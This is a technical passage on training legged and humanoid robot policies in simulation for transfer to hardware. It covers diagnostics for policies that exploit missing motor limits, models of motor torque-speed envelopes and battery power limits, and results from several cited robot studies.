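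The choice of reward affects how strongly training pushes toward such errors. Rewarding a policy for throwing a ball as far as possible favours any error that lengthens the throw, whereas rewarding it for following a reference motion gives it little benefit from departing from that motion. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained throwing policies in several versions of the simulator and ran them on a real robot arm, which they later mounted on a four-legged robot. The policy from the default simulator moved erratically and failed to throw the ball. Domain randomization also produced unstable behaviour.

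Fey and colleagues then trained a neural network on recordings from the real arm to correct the torque in the simulator. The policy trained with this correction threw farthest on the real arm, and its simulated and real distances matched most closely. Two other corrected simulators predicted promising throws, but these transferred less well to the real arm. The correction covered friction, lag and other effects in the arm's gearing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a torque limit. The default policy's failure also doesn't prove exploitation, because the policy may have been unstable on the real arm.

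For the whole robot, the team also limited torque according to speed and capped the arm's total power, because the real arm otherwise tended to enter a protective state. The finished robot threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. A policy can stay within every motor limit and still exceed the strength of the parts that the motors move. During development, the arm's violent motions had broken two of its links and bent a third, and the team had to reinforce it.

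### A diagnostic procedure

To test a policy, an engineer can freeze it and record its commands, joint speeds and torques while it performs its most demanding tasks. The recording should include both the torque the controller requests and the torque the simulator applies. Random exploration should be off, because it looks like jitter.

| Measurement | How to make it | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
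| Torque against speed | Plot each joint's samples over the motor's torque-speed envelope | Samples outside the envelope |
| Command values | Count how often each part of the range occurs | Most commands near the two extremes |
| Command spectrum | Take a Fourier transform of the commands | Much variation at frequencies the task doesn't need |
| Mechanical power | Multiply torque by speed; find the peak for each joint and for all joints together | A peak above what the motor or supply can deliver |
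| Limited re-run | Run the frozen policy again with real limits, added one at a time | A large drop in score |

*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) describes the torque-speed envelope of a driving motor as roughly a trapezoid, with peak torque as its flat top. Braking needs a separate boundary. Samples near the edge are acceptable. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a one-legged robot to do a front flip with the envelope enforced. Its knee operated close to the boundary around take-off, and the flip succeeded on hardware.

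Even a few samples outside the envelope can matter. In a two-second motion, a 50-millisecond push accounts for 2.5% of the samples, but it may determine whether the robot leaves the ground. It is therefore better to count these samples by phase of the motion and record how far outside the envelope each one lies.

A count of zero may mean only that the simulator clips the torque before recording it, so the requested torque needs checking too. A request beyond the limit is harmless if the real drive clips it the same way, but some drives shut down instead. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) penalizes braking power above 150 watts in a humanoid's knees, because policies could otherwise exploit the simulator's clipping and trip the overcurrent protection on the real robot.

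**Command spectrum.** Jiang and colleagues subtract the mean from each command, add up the power at each frequency across all commands, and divide by the total between 0.5 and 25 Hz. At 50 commands a second, 25 Hz is the highest frequency a command can contain. The mean change from one command to the next is a simpler measure, but it can be the same for slow movement and jitter. A 1 Hz sine wave between −1 and 1 changes by about 0.08 per command on average, and so does a command that alternates between 0.04 and −0.04. In the spectrum, the sine wave appears at 1 Hz and the alternating command at 25 Hz. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) likewise found a frequency-based measure more sensitive to small, fast components than the mean change.

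But when the sine wave and the alternation occur together, the alternation makes up only 0.3% of the total power, so a large slow motion can hide jitter if the spectrum shows only shares. A report should therefore also give the absolute power at high frequencies. Sharp switches can look like jitter in the spectrum. A command that switches between extremes twice a second in each direction has roughly a tenth of its power above 8 Hz, a larger share than in Jiang and colleagues' jittery policy. The count of command values helps to distinguish sharp switching from jitter. Neither the spectrum nor the count would reliably catch the slow swaying that remained in some of Jiang and colleagues' policies, because each command differed little from the last.

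Each joint can stay within its own limits while the robot as a whole needs too much mechanical power. Six joints using 300 watts each at the same moment need 1,800 watts, which the supply may not be able to deliver. Fey and colleagues add the absolute values of the joints' power, so that braking in one joint can't cancel driving in another. This is cautious, because some braking energy can return to the supply. *OmniXtreme* (2026) measures braking power separately for each joint and counts only the part above a threshold.

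Averages can hide the problem. In a hardware test of two humanoid policies, *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) found nearly the same mean torque, 4.52 and 4.53 newton-metres, but peaks of 54.5 and 75.2. Mechanical power also misses static loads, because a motor holding a heavy arm in place produces no mechanical power but still draws current and heats up. A single-step spike at ground contact, however, may be a numerical error rather than a sign of exploitation, which a replay with a smaller time step can reveal.

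Re-running the trained policy with the missing limits switched on is the most informative measurement, because it tests whether the policy depends on capabilities the real robot lacks. Kang and colleagues trained a second flipping policy with only fixed limits on torque and speed, and it completed the flip in that simulator. When they switched on the full actuator envelope without retraining, the robot rotated too slowly and landed before completing the turn. The requested torques exceeded the envelope during take-off and again when the knee folded in mid-air.

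Adding limits one at a time shows which ones matter. In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a small humanoid with knee torques of up to 112 newton-metres, although the real robot's limit was 40. With only the real torque limits added in simulation, the robot still stayed upright in at least 98% of 200 test motions. Delay had a much larger effect. With the torque limits, sensor noise and a 40-millisecond delay, success over 1,985 motions fell from 97.5% to 76.7%, while with a 20-millisecond delay it was still 95.5%. Under the same policy, the real robot's legs shook during steps and turns.

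Further training with the real torque limits, random delays, varied gains and a penalty near the torque limits raised success at 40 milliseconds to 96.6%. On the real robot, a nearly finished version of the retrained policy spent 1.1% of a forward lunge at a torque limit, down from 8.1%. The share of leg motion above 4 Hz fell from 29% to 10%. Kolesnichenko and colleagues didn't test the four changes separately, so it's unclear which of them caused the improvement.

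A policy can pass the re-run and still fail on the robot, because a re-run can reveal only the limits that someone has added and the damage that the score measures. In Wiberg and colleagues' simulations, policy A remained the best of the four after they added delays and sensor noise. But their score didn't measure shaking, and their simulator didn't represent the hydraulic circuits explicitly.

A drop in score is also ambiguous, because the policy may rely on impossible torque or may just not be adapted to limits on its commands. Training a new policy with the limits on helps to separate the two explanations. If the new policy matches the old score, the task doesn't require the extra torque. If it scores lower after comparable training, part of the old score probably came from the missing limit. Kang and colleagues' policy trained with the envelope completed the flip on the real robot, so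 the flip was possible, but not with the torques that the other policy commanded.

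## Measuring and modelling a motor's torque-speed limits

Re-running a policy with real limits, or training a new one under them, requires a formula for the torque a joint can deliver at each speed. Two equations and a few datasheet numbers give a good first version. Most refinements matter near a motor's top speed, where a policy trained to run as fast as possible will often operate.

### The envelope from two equations

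A current i in the winding produces a torque τ proportional to it, and a motor turning at speed ω generates a back-EMF proportional to ω. The supply voltage v has to match the back-EMF and also push the current through the winding's resistance R:

τ = Ki

v = iR + Kω

The motor constant K is the same number in both equations because energy is conserved. Multiplying the second equation by i splits the electrical power vi into i²R, which heats the winding, and Kiω, which equals the mechanical power τω. Solving for torque gives

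τ = (K/R)(v − Kω)

At full voltage, the motor's torque falls linearly with speed, from Kv/R at standstill to zero at a speed of v/K. The drive electronics also cap the current at i_max, which caps the torque at K × i_max. The maximum torque of a driving motor is therefore constant up to a speed of (v − i_max R)/K, then falls linearly to zero. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N.

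Take a motor with K = 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and R = 0.2 ohms, a 48-volt supply, a 40-ampere current cap and 9:1 gearing. The cap limits the motor to 4 newton-metres, or 36 at the joint if the gearbox loses nothing. Pushing 40 amperes through the winding takes 8 volts. That leaves 40 volts for the back-EMF, so the motor can produce full torque up to 400 rad/s, which is 44.4 rad/s at the joint.

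At a joint speed of 48 rad/s, the motor turns at 432 rad/s and generates a back-EMF of 43.2 volts. The remaining 4.8 volts of the 48-volt supply drive 24 amperes through the motor, which produces 21.6 newton-metres at the joint. A simulator with a flat torque cap still delivers 36 newton-metres, two thirds more. At 53.3 rad/s, the back-EMF equals the supply voltage and the motor has no driving torque left.

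Above the corner speed, each volt changes the available torque at this joint by 4.5 newton-metres, so a small error in the assumed voltage causes a large error in torque. If the drive can apply only the usual 90% of the supply voltage, the motor gets 43.2 volts. The corner speed then drops to 39.1 rad/s, and the driving torque at 48 rad/s is zero instead of 21.6 newton-metres.

Braking has a different limit because the back-EMF helps drive the current. At 48 rad/s the drive needs only 35.2 volts to hold a braking current of 40 amperes, so the full 36 newton-metres are available. Google DeepMind shows that the envelope is a parallelogram, not a rectangle, when plotted for both directions of torque and speed. A simulator that ignores this difference between driving and braking will underestimate how hard a leg can brake when its foot lands.

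### Flat caps, straight lines and a curved limit

Robot description files usually give each joint one maximum torque and one maximum speed. If these are the motor's two extremes (36 newton-metres and 53.3 rad/s in the example), they allow combinations of torque and speed that the motor can't reach. *Booster Lab* (2026) instead takes both limits from the corner of each measured torque-speed curve, which gives 60 newton-metres and 12.57 rad/s for the knee of the Booster T1 humanoid. In the example, this method would give 36 newton-metres and 44.4 rad/s. A driving motor can deliver every combination within these limits, but the policy can't use speeds between 44.4 and 53.3 rad/s.

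The DC line keeps that range. It limits torque to the lower of the cap and the sloping line. It needs three numbers, which Google DeepMind matches to Isaac Lab's settings: saturation_effort is the torque the line would reach at standstill, effort_limit is the cap, and velocity_limit is the speed at which the line reaches zero. For the example joint, these are 216 newton-metres, 36 newton-metres and 53.3 rad/s. The joint never delivers 216 newton-metres, since that would take 240 amperes, but the line's slope depends on that number.

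Entering the peak torque of 36 newton-metres as saturation_effort makes the simulated motor much weaker than the real one. The torque limit then starts falling at standstill and is only 6 newton-metres at 44.4 rad/s, where the real joint can still produce 36. Fey and colleagues used a limit of this shape for their throwing robot, falling from maximum torque at standstill to zero at maximum speed. It is safe for hardware, but stricter than the physics requires if the maximum torque comes from a current cap. *OmniXtreme* also uses a torque limit that falls with speed.

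The DC line slightly overstates what brushless motors, which most legged robots use, can do. The drive feeds a brushless motor's three windings alternating currents synchronized with the turning magnets. Engineers describe these currents on two axes that turn with the rotor. Current on the q-axis produces torque. The d-axis points along the magnets' field, and a common control method keeps its current at zero.

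The DC line assumes that the d-axis voltage is then zero too. But each winding is also an inductor, and it takes extra voltage to push an alternating current through an inductor. This voltage grows with both speed and current, and it appears on the d-axis. Tao and colleagues, who built the sprinting robot BlackPanther2, write the two voltages as

v_d = −pωLi

v_q = Ri + pωψ

where i is the q-axis current, p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, L is the inductance and ψ is the magnets' flux. The product pψ plays the part of K in the back-EMF. The drive can supply any combination for which v_d² + v_q² stays below the square of its maximum voltage, so voltage spent on the d-axis is not available for torque.

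Suppose pL is 0.001 in the example motor, so the d-axis needs 0.001 volts per ampere for each rad/s. At the old corner of 400 rad/s and 40 amperes, the d-axis needs 16 volts and the q-axis 48. Together they need √(16² + 48²) = 50.6 volts, more than the supply can provide. The corner speed at the joint therefore falls from 44.4 to 41.8 rad/s, and the line beyond the corner becomes a curve.

The other refinement is magnetic saturation. An iron core strengthens a motor's magnetic field, but as the iron approaches its maximum magnetization, each additional ampere adds less torque. Tao and colleagues fit this loss with a quadratic formula:

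output torque = τ_c (1 − α|τ_c|/τ_m)

Here τ_c is the commanded torque, τ_m the maximum torque and α a constant fitted to measurements. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, which describes the running robot KAIST Hound, cites a convention that defines peak torque as the point where the motor's output falls 20% short of a linear response. With α = 0.2, a command of 36 newton-metres produces 28.8, and a command of 18 produces 16.2. Hound's developers corrected for saturation on the robot instead. They measured torque against current on single motors, fitted a quadratic curve and used it to raise the current command. This correction works until the current reaches the drive's cap.

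The table gives the example joint's maximum driving torque in newton-metres, with the assumed values for inductance and saturation.

| Joint speed | Flat cap | DC line | With d-axis voltage | With d-axis voltage and saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rad/s | 36 | 36 | 36 | 28.8 |
| 44.4 rad/s | 36 | 36 | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| 48 rad/s | 36 | 21.6 | 18.1 | 16.2 |
| 53.3 rad/s | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saturation reduces torque whenever the current is high, even at standstill, while the d-axis voltage lowers the limit only at high speed under load. The flat cap still has the largest error in the table, so an engineer who has time for only one correction should add the DC line.

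### Networks trained on recordings

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the actuator formula with a neural network. The four-legged robot it uses, ANYmal, has springs between its motors and joints, and an earlier formula-based model of these actuators had nearly a hundred parameters. The network receives a joint's current position error and speed, along with their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. It uses these to predict the torque, including the effects of delays, springs and the built-in controller. The network has only three layers of 32 units, but evaluating it for all 12 joints took about half of the simulator's running time.

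Hwangbo and colleagues collected training data by moving the robot's feet in sine waves at 1 to 25 Hz, in and out of contact with the ground, and pushing the robot by hand. Recording 12 identical joints 400 times a second gave over a million samples in less than four minutes. On held-out data, the network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal actuator model. On data from trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74.

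Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot. Those trained with an ideal actuator, or with a formula-based model the team tuned for more than a week, fell before completing a step. Their legs shook violently, so Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that these two models handled delays badly. The falls are therefore good evidence for modelling the whole actuator, but we can't tell from them how much the torque-speed limit contributed.

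A network can learn the limit only from recordings in which the motor reaches it. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a platform for training robots that play against each other. Its developers recorded 12.5 minutes of circles, diagonals and straight sweeps, with commanded speeds of up to 0.7 metres per second. The network trained on this recording learned where the motors could no longer produce the commanded acceleration. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network trained only on one robot walking backward on flat ground. Its developers suspected that this narrow recording limited the network, and that the network might suit only that robot.

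Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, compared neural networks with a formula on a four-legged robot weighing over 300 kilograms. The formula's four coefficients set how strongly the joint is pulled toward its target, how quickly existing torque decays, how much drag is added, and how much the torque is corrected when an impact forces the joint against the actuator. They fitted the coefficients to 20 seconds of walking data and trained three kinds of network on the same data.

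In five further walks, the formula's typical error was 7 to 11 newton-metres, compared with 27 to 58 for the networks. The difference was larger in training, where a simulated robot falls constantly and undergoes impacts that the recording doesn't contain. The networks often gave unreasonable torques in those conditions, and training with them failed. Twenty seconds is very little data for a network, so the result mainly supports using a formula when data are scarce. The robot is also hydraulic, so its limits come from fluid pressure and flow instead of back-EMF.

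The torque that a network should learn to predict can also be hard to measure. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) notes that Hwangbo and colleagues' method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. Torque estimated from motor current does not account for what happens inside a complicated gearbox. A network that Fey and colleagues trained on such estimates stayed accurate enough over a five-second throw, but over five minutes the simulated arm's motion diverged from the real arm's.

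The correction network used for their longest throws needed no torque measurements, because it was trained with reinforcement learning to make the simulated joint angles match the recorded ones. Their explicit limits on torque and power are a sensible addition, because a formula still holds outside the range covered by the recordings.

### Datasheets, bench tests and robot logs

A datasheet provides most of the values needed for the DC line, normally including resistance. K is the torque constant. It is also the reciprocal of the speed constant in radians per second per volt, so 95.5 revolutions per minute per volt corresponds to K = 0.1. The two values of K can differ because the manufacturer measures the torque constant with the rotor locked, where saturation can lower it, and the speed constant with the motor spinning and no current flowing. The current cap is the lower of the drive's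 limit and the motor's. A datasheet's continuous and peak currents give very different caps, and which one to use depends on how long the motor has to hold the torque.

NVIDIA's procedure also accounts for the limits of the mechanical parts. The joint's maximum torque is the lowest of the limits set by the drive's current, the motor and the gearbox. If the example gearbox could carry only 30 newton-metres, the joint's maximum torque would be 30 newton-metres. The joint's maximum speed is likewise the lowest of the voltage limit, the motor's mechanical limit and the gearbox's input limit. A gearbox with an input limit of 4,000 revolutions per minute would limit the example joint to 46.5 rad/s, which is below the voltage limit.

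The slope of the line is R/K² divided by the square of the gear ratio, which is 0.247 rad/s per newton-metre here. For motors with high inductance, NVIDIA recommends drawing the line from the no-load speed to the rated operating point instead, which approximates the d-axis effect without new equations. If the rated point lies at the corner of the example's curved envelope, the line gives 16.6 newton-metres at 48 rad/s, slightly below the 18.1 on the curve.

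Multiplying K by the gearbox's efficiency to account for its losses, as Google DeepMind suggests, makes the simulated joint's no-load speed too high, because K also sets the back-EMF in MuJoCo's dcmotor. With 90% efficiency, K falls to 0.09 and the no-load speed rises from 53.3 to 59.3 rad/s. At 48 rad/s, the simulated joint then delivers 32.4 newton-metres, whereas the real joint delivers 19.4. Keeping K unchanged while dividing the resistance by 0.9 and multiplying the torque cap by 0.9 gives the correct driving limit, although it slightly changes the simulated heating.

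On a test stand, an engineer holds the motor at a constant speed against a brake and measures the torque on the shaft or the housing. No torque goes into accelerating the rotor, so the reading equals the motor's output torque. Repeating the measurement at full command over a range of speeds gives the torque-speed envelope, including losses that the datasheet omits. Measuring torque with the rotor locked while raising the current in steps gives the saturation curve.

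An engineer can fit a motor model to robot logs without a test stand by sending the recorded commands to a simulated joint and adjusting its parameters until the simulated motion matches the recording. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* compares this method with a bench test on a small servo with 210:1 gearing. A network trained on bench torques predicted the joint angle with an average error of 14.2 milliradians. The error was 7.5 milliradians for a network fitted to motion logs and 8.7 for a formula with only three fitted numbers (two controller gains and the rotor's inertia).

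The same researchers fitted a simulator to a small walking robot, the miniPi, and trained a policy in it. On hardware, the robot covered 1.64 metres in seven seconds, compared with 1.12 metres for a policy trained with the simulator's default actuator values, and it veered off course much less. The researchers adjusted rotor inertia, friction and damping in this fit, but no torque-speed limit.

Neither comparison shows that logs are better for finding the envelope. The bench data in the servo test came mostly from steady speeds, while the score depended on changing speeds. The envelope describes what a motor can do at each steady speed, which a bench test measures well. Logs may not reach the limit, since few teams want to drive an expensive robot that hard with a policy they don't yet trust. It is therefore usually safer to take the envelope from a datasheet or a test stand and use logs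 to fit inertia, friction and delay.

### Running robots trained with motor limits

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Sim-to-Real*, 2018) added motor equations to the Bullet simulator for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot whose motors drive the legs without gears. Bullet originally used a mathematical constraint that made each joint meet its target by the end of every time step. Policies trained this way learned to walk slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately when it ran them.

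Tan and colleagues replaced the constraint with the equations for a DC motor. But controllers that worked in simulation often made the real Minitaur sink toward the ground or left it unable to lift its feet. The cause was motor saturation, which they added to the model as a piecewise linear curve. They also added the measured delays, 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and typically 15 to 19 for the policy. Training then produced a gallop of 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. Without either the actuator model or the delays, the learned controllers did not work on the real robot.

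The clearest hardware test of the torque-speed limit itself used KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram robot. During training, its developers converted each joint's torque and speed into motor torque and speed, clipped the torque to the envelope and converted it back. For the knee, the conversion must include the hip's speed, because turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox. The knee motor's speed is the knee's gear ratio times the knee speed, plus the hip speed. With the example's numbers, a hip turning at 10 rad/s in the same direction as the knee would reduce the torque available at the knee by 4.5 newton-metres just above the knee's corner speed.

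The team trained one policy with the envelope and another without it, and both reached 6.5 metres per second in their training simulators. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the envelope also reached 6.5, but the other reached only 4.5 and fell at 5. Removing the envelope reduced the robot's speed more than either of the team's other changes. The robot reached 6.0 without a reward for a symmetrical gait and 5.5 with its original, heavier feet.

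The developers located the problem by applying the envelope, in simulation, to the policy that had trained without it. The policy's reward didn't change below 3 metres per second, where the motors stayed within their limits, but it fell from about 4 metres per second, and the loss grew with speed. On hardware, the difference between simulated and real reward also kept growing with speed for this policy, but stopped growing above 3.5 metres per second for the one trained with the envelope.

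Tao and colleagues (September 2026) compare a flat cap, the DC line and the refined model on BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram robot with a 60-volt supply. Their motor model treats the supply voltage as fixed, whereas work on Boston Dynamics' Spot also models the battery's changing voltage. They trained policies in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, with 4,096 simulated robots at once, and measured the policies' top speeds in MuJoCo.

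They also changed how they set the robot's target speed in training. The usual method draws a target at random from the whole range, so a robot standing still may suddenly have to run at 10 metres per second. Their adaptive schedule keeps each new target within 1 metre per second of the robot's current speed. A schedule with fixed accelerations made training collapse.

| Motor limit in training | Target speeds | Top speed in MuJoCo | Rocking of the body (full method = 1) |
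|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cap | Random | 9.4 m/s | 0.88 |
| Flat cap | Adaptive | 11.0 m/s | 1.21 |
| DC line | Adaptive | 11.7 m/s | 1.07 |
| Refined model | Random | 11.0 m/s | 1.45 |
| Refined model | Adaptive | 12.4 m/s | 1.00 |

Tao and colleagues report a top speed 32% above their baseline of 9.4 metres per second, but the baseline lacks both the refined motor model and the adaptive schedule. With the adaptive schedule in both cases, replacing the flat cap with the refined model raised the top speed by 13%, from 11.0 to 12.4 metres per second. The DC line accounts for half of that gain. The schedule contributed as much as the motor model, since removing either one from the full method lowers the top speed to 11.0.

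These differences come from simulation. The table gives one speed per variant with no spread, so some of the 0.7 metres per second between the DC line and the refined model could be chance. The MuJoCo tests also used what Tao and colleagues call "realistic dynamic constraints", which presumably include the refined envelope. If so, only the policy trained with that envelope was tested under the limits it had trained with. The comparison is good evidence that a mismatched envelope reduces speed, but it does not show that the refined envelope matches the real motor.

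In hardware tests, the robot ran 100 metres outdoors on concrete in 11.67 seconds, peaking at 11.65 metres per second. It reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill, where tethers guarded against falls and sideways drift but were slack at top speed. Tao and colleagues believe this is a record for four-legged robots. The measured torques and speeds agreed closely with the simulated ones, even for the hind-leg hip motors, which ran near their limits. But the team reports hardware speeds only for the full method, so it is unknown how fast the real robot would have run after training with a flat cap or the DC line.

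### Why a tighter limit made the robot faster

Modelling the motor's torque-speed limit can only lower the best score in the training simulator, but it need not make the real robot slower, because the real motor has that limit whether or not the simulator includes it. A policy trained with a flat torque cap is optimized for a stronger machine, and its motion may be poor once the real motor cuts the torque. If training finds the best motion in both cases and the simulator is otherwise accurate, a policy trained with the correct envelope will be at least as fast on the robot as one trained with the flat cap, because it is optimized for what the real motor can deliver.

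When the motor delivers less torque than a running policy relies on, the robot pushes against the ground too weakly for the rest of the stride. Tao and colleagues describe a loss of power followed by oscillation, with the body pitching more and more near top speed. The joints also depend on one another. In Tao and colleagues' simulations without an accurate envelope, stronger hips made the knees' work easier, so a policy could learn to divide the work in a way that the real hips couldn't sustain. A policy trained within the envelope has to find a gait that works with the available torque.

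Making a simulator more restrictive doesn't help by itself, though. Minitaur's original simulator seems to have damped the joints too heavily, and Tan and colleagues think this is why the robot learned only a slow walk. A more accurate model allowed more movement, which produced a faster gait. A BlackPanther2 trained with a torque-speed envelope well inside its motors' real one would probably also run more slowly than it could.

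## Modelling the power supply and the cost of energy

Joints can overload the battery they share even when each stays inside its own torque-speed envelope. The example motor from the previous section draws 40 amperes at 48 volts when it drives its joint with full torque at the corner speed of 44.4 rad/s. That is 1,920 watts, of which 1,600 move the joint and 320 heat the winding. A battery that can deliver 60 amperes at 48 volts supplies 2,880 watts, which is enough for one and a half such joints, while a four-legged robot usually has twelve.

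### The bus power balance

The power drawn from the shared supply is

P_bus = P_idle + Σ cτ² + Σ τω

P_idle is what the computers, sensors and motor drives use while the robot does nothing. The first sum is the heat in the windings, with c = R/(K²N²), or 0.247 watts per square newton-metre for the example joint. The second is mechanical power, which is negative when a joint brakes. The same 36 newton-metres can therefore load the supply very differently:

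| Example joint at 36 newton-metres | Winding heat | Mechanical power | Drawn from the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 320 W | 0 W | 320 W |
| Driving at 44.4 rad/s | 320 W | 1,600 W | 1,920 W |
| Braking at 8.9 rad/s | 320 W | −320 W | 0 W |
| Braking at 44.4 rad/s | 320 W | −1,600 W | −1,280 W |

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) fitted this balance to the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, using its own voltage and current readings. They measured the idle power with the robot resting and its motors passive, then estimated the winding coefficient and its rise with temperature from standing and walking. They averaged the readings over each stretch of activity before fitting, so the result supports the balance for energy use over minutes, but not necessarily for peaks of a few milliseconds. They derived torque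 from motor current, so the mechanical term already includes friction. A simulator should likewise use the motor's torque before friction is subtracted, or it will undercount the power.

To enforce a power limit, a modeller can add up the bus power of all the requested torques and, if the total is too high, multiply every torque by the same factor s. Mechanical power is then proportional to s and winding heat to s². For two example joints at their corner speed on the 2,880-watt supply, ignoring idle power, 3,200s + 640s² = 2,880, which gives s = 0.78, or 28 newton-metres per joint. Equal scaling is an assumption, because real power electronics may reduce one joint's torque more than another's or shut the robot down.

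### Voltage sag

A battery has internal resistance, so its voltage drops as the current rises. If the 48-volt pack has a resistance of 0.133 ohms, a current of 60 amperes lowers the voltage by 8 volts, so the motors get 40 volts and the pack delivers 2,400 watts instead of 2,880. The example joint's corner speed falls from 44.4 to 35.6 rad/s, and its top speed falls from 53.3 to 44.4 rad/s. The driving torque available at 44.4 rad/s therefore falls from the full 36 newton-metres to zero.

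In a simulator that uses the DC line, voltage sag lowers two of the line's three parameters. The torque the line would reach at standstill and the speed at which its torque reaches zero are both proportional to voltage, so here the torque falls from 216 to 180 newton-metres and the speed from 53.3 to 44.4 rad/s. The torque cap stays at 36 newton-metres because it depends on the drive's current limit.

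Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, used this rescaling for a humanoid that jumps up to monkey bars, swings along them and jumps down. In their model, the voltage drops from 51 volts by 0.0375 volts for each newton-metre of torque, summed over all joints, to a minimum of 30 volts. It approaches its new value with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. They compute each step's motor limits from the previous step's voltage, which avoids solving for voltage and torque together.

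On the real robot, the estimated mechanical power of the joints peaked at 2.11 kilowatts during the jump up, and the battery voltage fell as low as 34.7 volts. By the rescaling rule, that voltage drop reduces each motor's standstill torque and top speed by about a third. Before the team modelled the battery, the jump drew enough current to brown out the robot, as the voltage fell too low for its electronics. With the model and a penalty for voltages below 40 volts, the robot didn't brown out in any hardware trial and completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weaker simulated motors from that of the penalty.

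Computing sag from torque ignores the joint's speed. A joint that holds 36 newton-metres without moving lowers the simulated voltage as much as one that drives at its corner speed, although the second draws six times the power. Ongan and colleagues tuned their model to logs of real jumps, so it should be more accurate for jumping than for long static poses. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) instead sums the motor currents of 14 small servos. Under full load, the simulated supply drops from 7.4 to 6.0 volts, and each servo loses 19% of its peak torque. Summing motor currents also overstates sag at low speed. Holding 40 amperes in the stationary example motor takes only 8 volts, so an ideal drive draws 6.7 amperes from the 48-volt supply.

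### Braking energy

When the example joint brakes at 44.4 rad/s, 1,280 watts flow back to the bus. If no other joint uses this power at that moment, the battery has to absorb it. Robots differ in how much they recover. Ségas and colleagues count all of the Go2's braking power as returned, apart from winding heat. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, count 30% of net braking power as recovered on two of their robots and none on ANYmal. A simulator that counts all braking power as recovered on a robot like ANYmal underestimates the energy needed to speed up a leg and then brake it.

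Power returned during braking can also stop a robot. In *OmniXtreme*'s hardware tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid, flips became stable once training included motor limits, and breakdancing once it also included wider randomization. Acrobatic motions still failed, mainly because the robot's power protection intervened. They became stable only after the researchers added a penalty on braking power in the knees, which grows with the square of the excess over a threshold. The final policy succeeded in 12 of 15 acrobatic trials. The comparison grades each skill as stable, unstable or failed, without counts. The researchers also added the measures in a fixed order, so it is unknown how much the penalty would achieve alone.

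### Spot and ANYmal at the limits of their supply

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the first policies they ran on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot produced less torque than expected, swung the legs too slowly and overshot their joint targets. They then fitted eight values that were wrong or missing in the simulator: joint friction for the hips and for the knees, and six values describing the knee's torque-speed curve. A lead screw drives each knee, so the available torque also depends on the knee's angle. The team took this relationship from Spot's documentation.

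Miller and colleagues compared the distributions of data from simulated and real runs, because comparing the runs moment by moment is difficult when small errors accumulate and Spot's sensors can't measure everything needed to start both runs in the same state. They drove the robot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and measured how far the distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs differed from those in simulation. An evolutionary search then tried 10 sets of the eight numbers in each of 100 rounds to reduce the difference.

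The search gave the knees 0.18 newton-metres of friction, compared with 0.008 for the hips. In one direction, the fitted knee can produce 97 newton-metres of torque up to 9.5 rad/s and has a top speed of 25 rad/s. Retraining the policy with these values and minor changes to the reward weights raised Spot's speed from about 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. Spot could also run with all feet off the ground for part of each stride, which had previously failed on hardware. The tripling in the title of the RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Triples Spot's Running Speed* (2025) is relative to Spot's factory controller, which reaches only 1.6 metres per second. The gain from better modelling is the 37% increase between the two learned policies.

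The knees still didn't match the simulation. When a leg swung forward, both the old and the new policy had trouble producing enough negative torque, and the leg swung more slowly than in simulation. Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on power distribution that their model leaves out. That is plausible, since the fitted curve allows one knee 97 × 9.48 = 920 watts of mechanical power, and the simulator lets several joints draw that much at once. But they didn't test the explanation by training with a power limit. The fitted curve may also already include part of the effect, because if a weak supply slows the knee and the search can adjust only the knee's own limits, it will lower those limits.

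The evidence is more direct for ANYmal. Bjelonic and colleagues developed a fitting method called PACE, which needs about 20 seconds of data and no torque sensors. They hang the robot in the air, swing its legs in sine waves of rising frequency and record the joint angles. A search over 4,096 parallel simulations then adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot, until the simulated angles match the recorded ones. A robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters to fit, and the search takes 10 to 24 hours.

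The walking policies were trained without randomizing these dynamics. When the policy was trained with no actuator model, ANYmal failed to walk forward and a crane had to catch it. When the policy was trained with PACE or the manufacturer's actuator network, the robot walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1.

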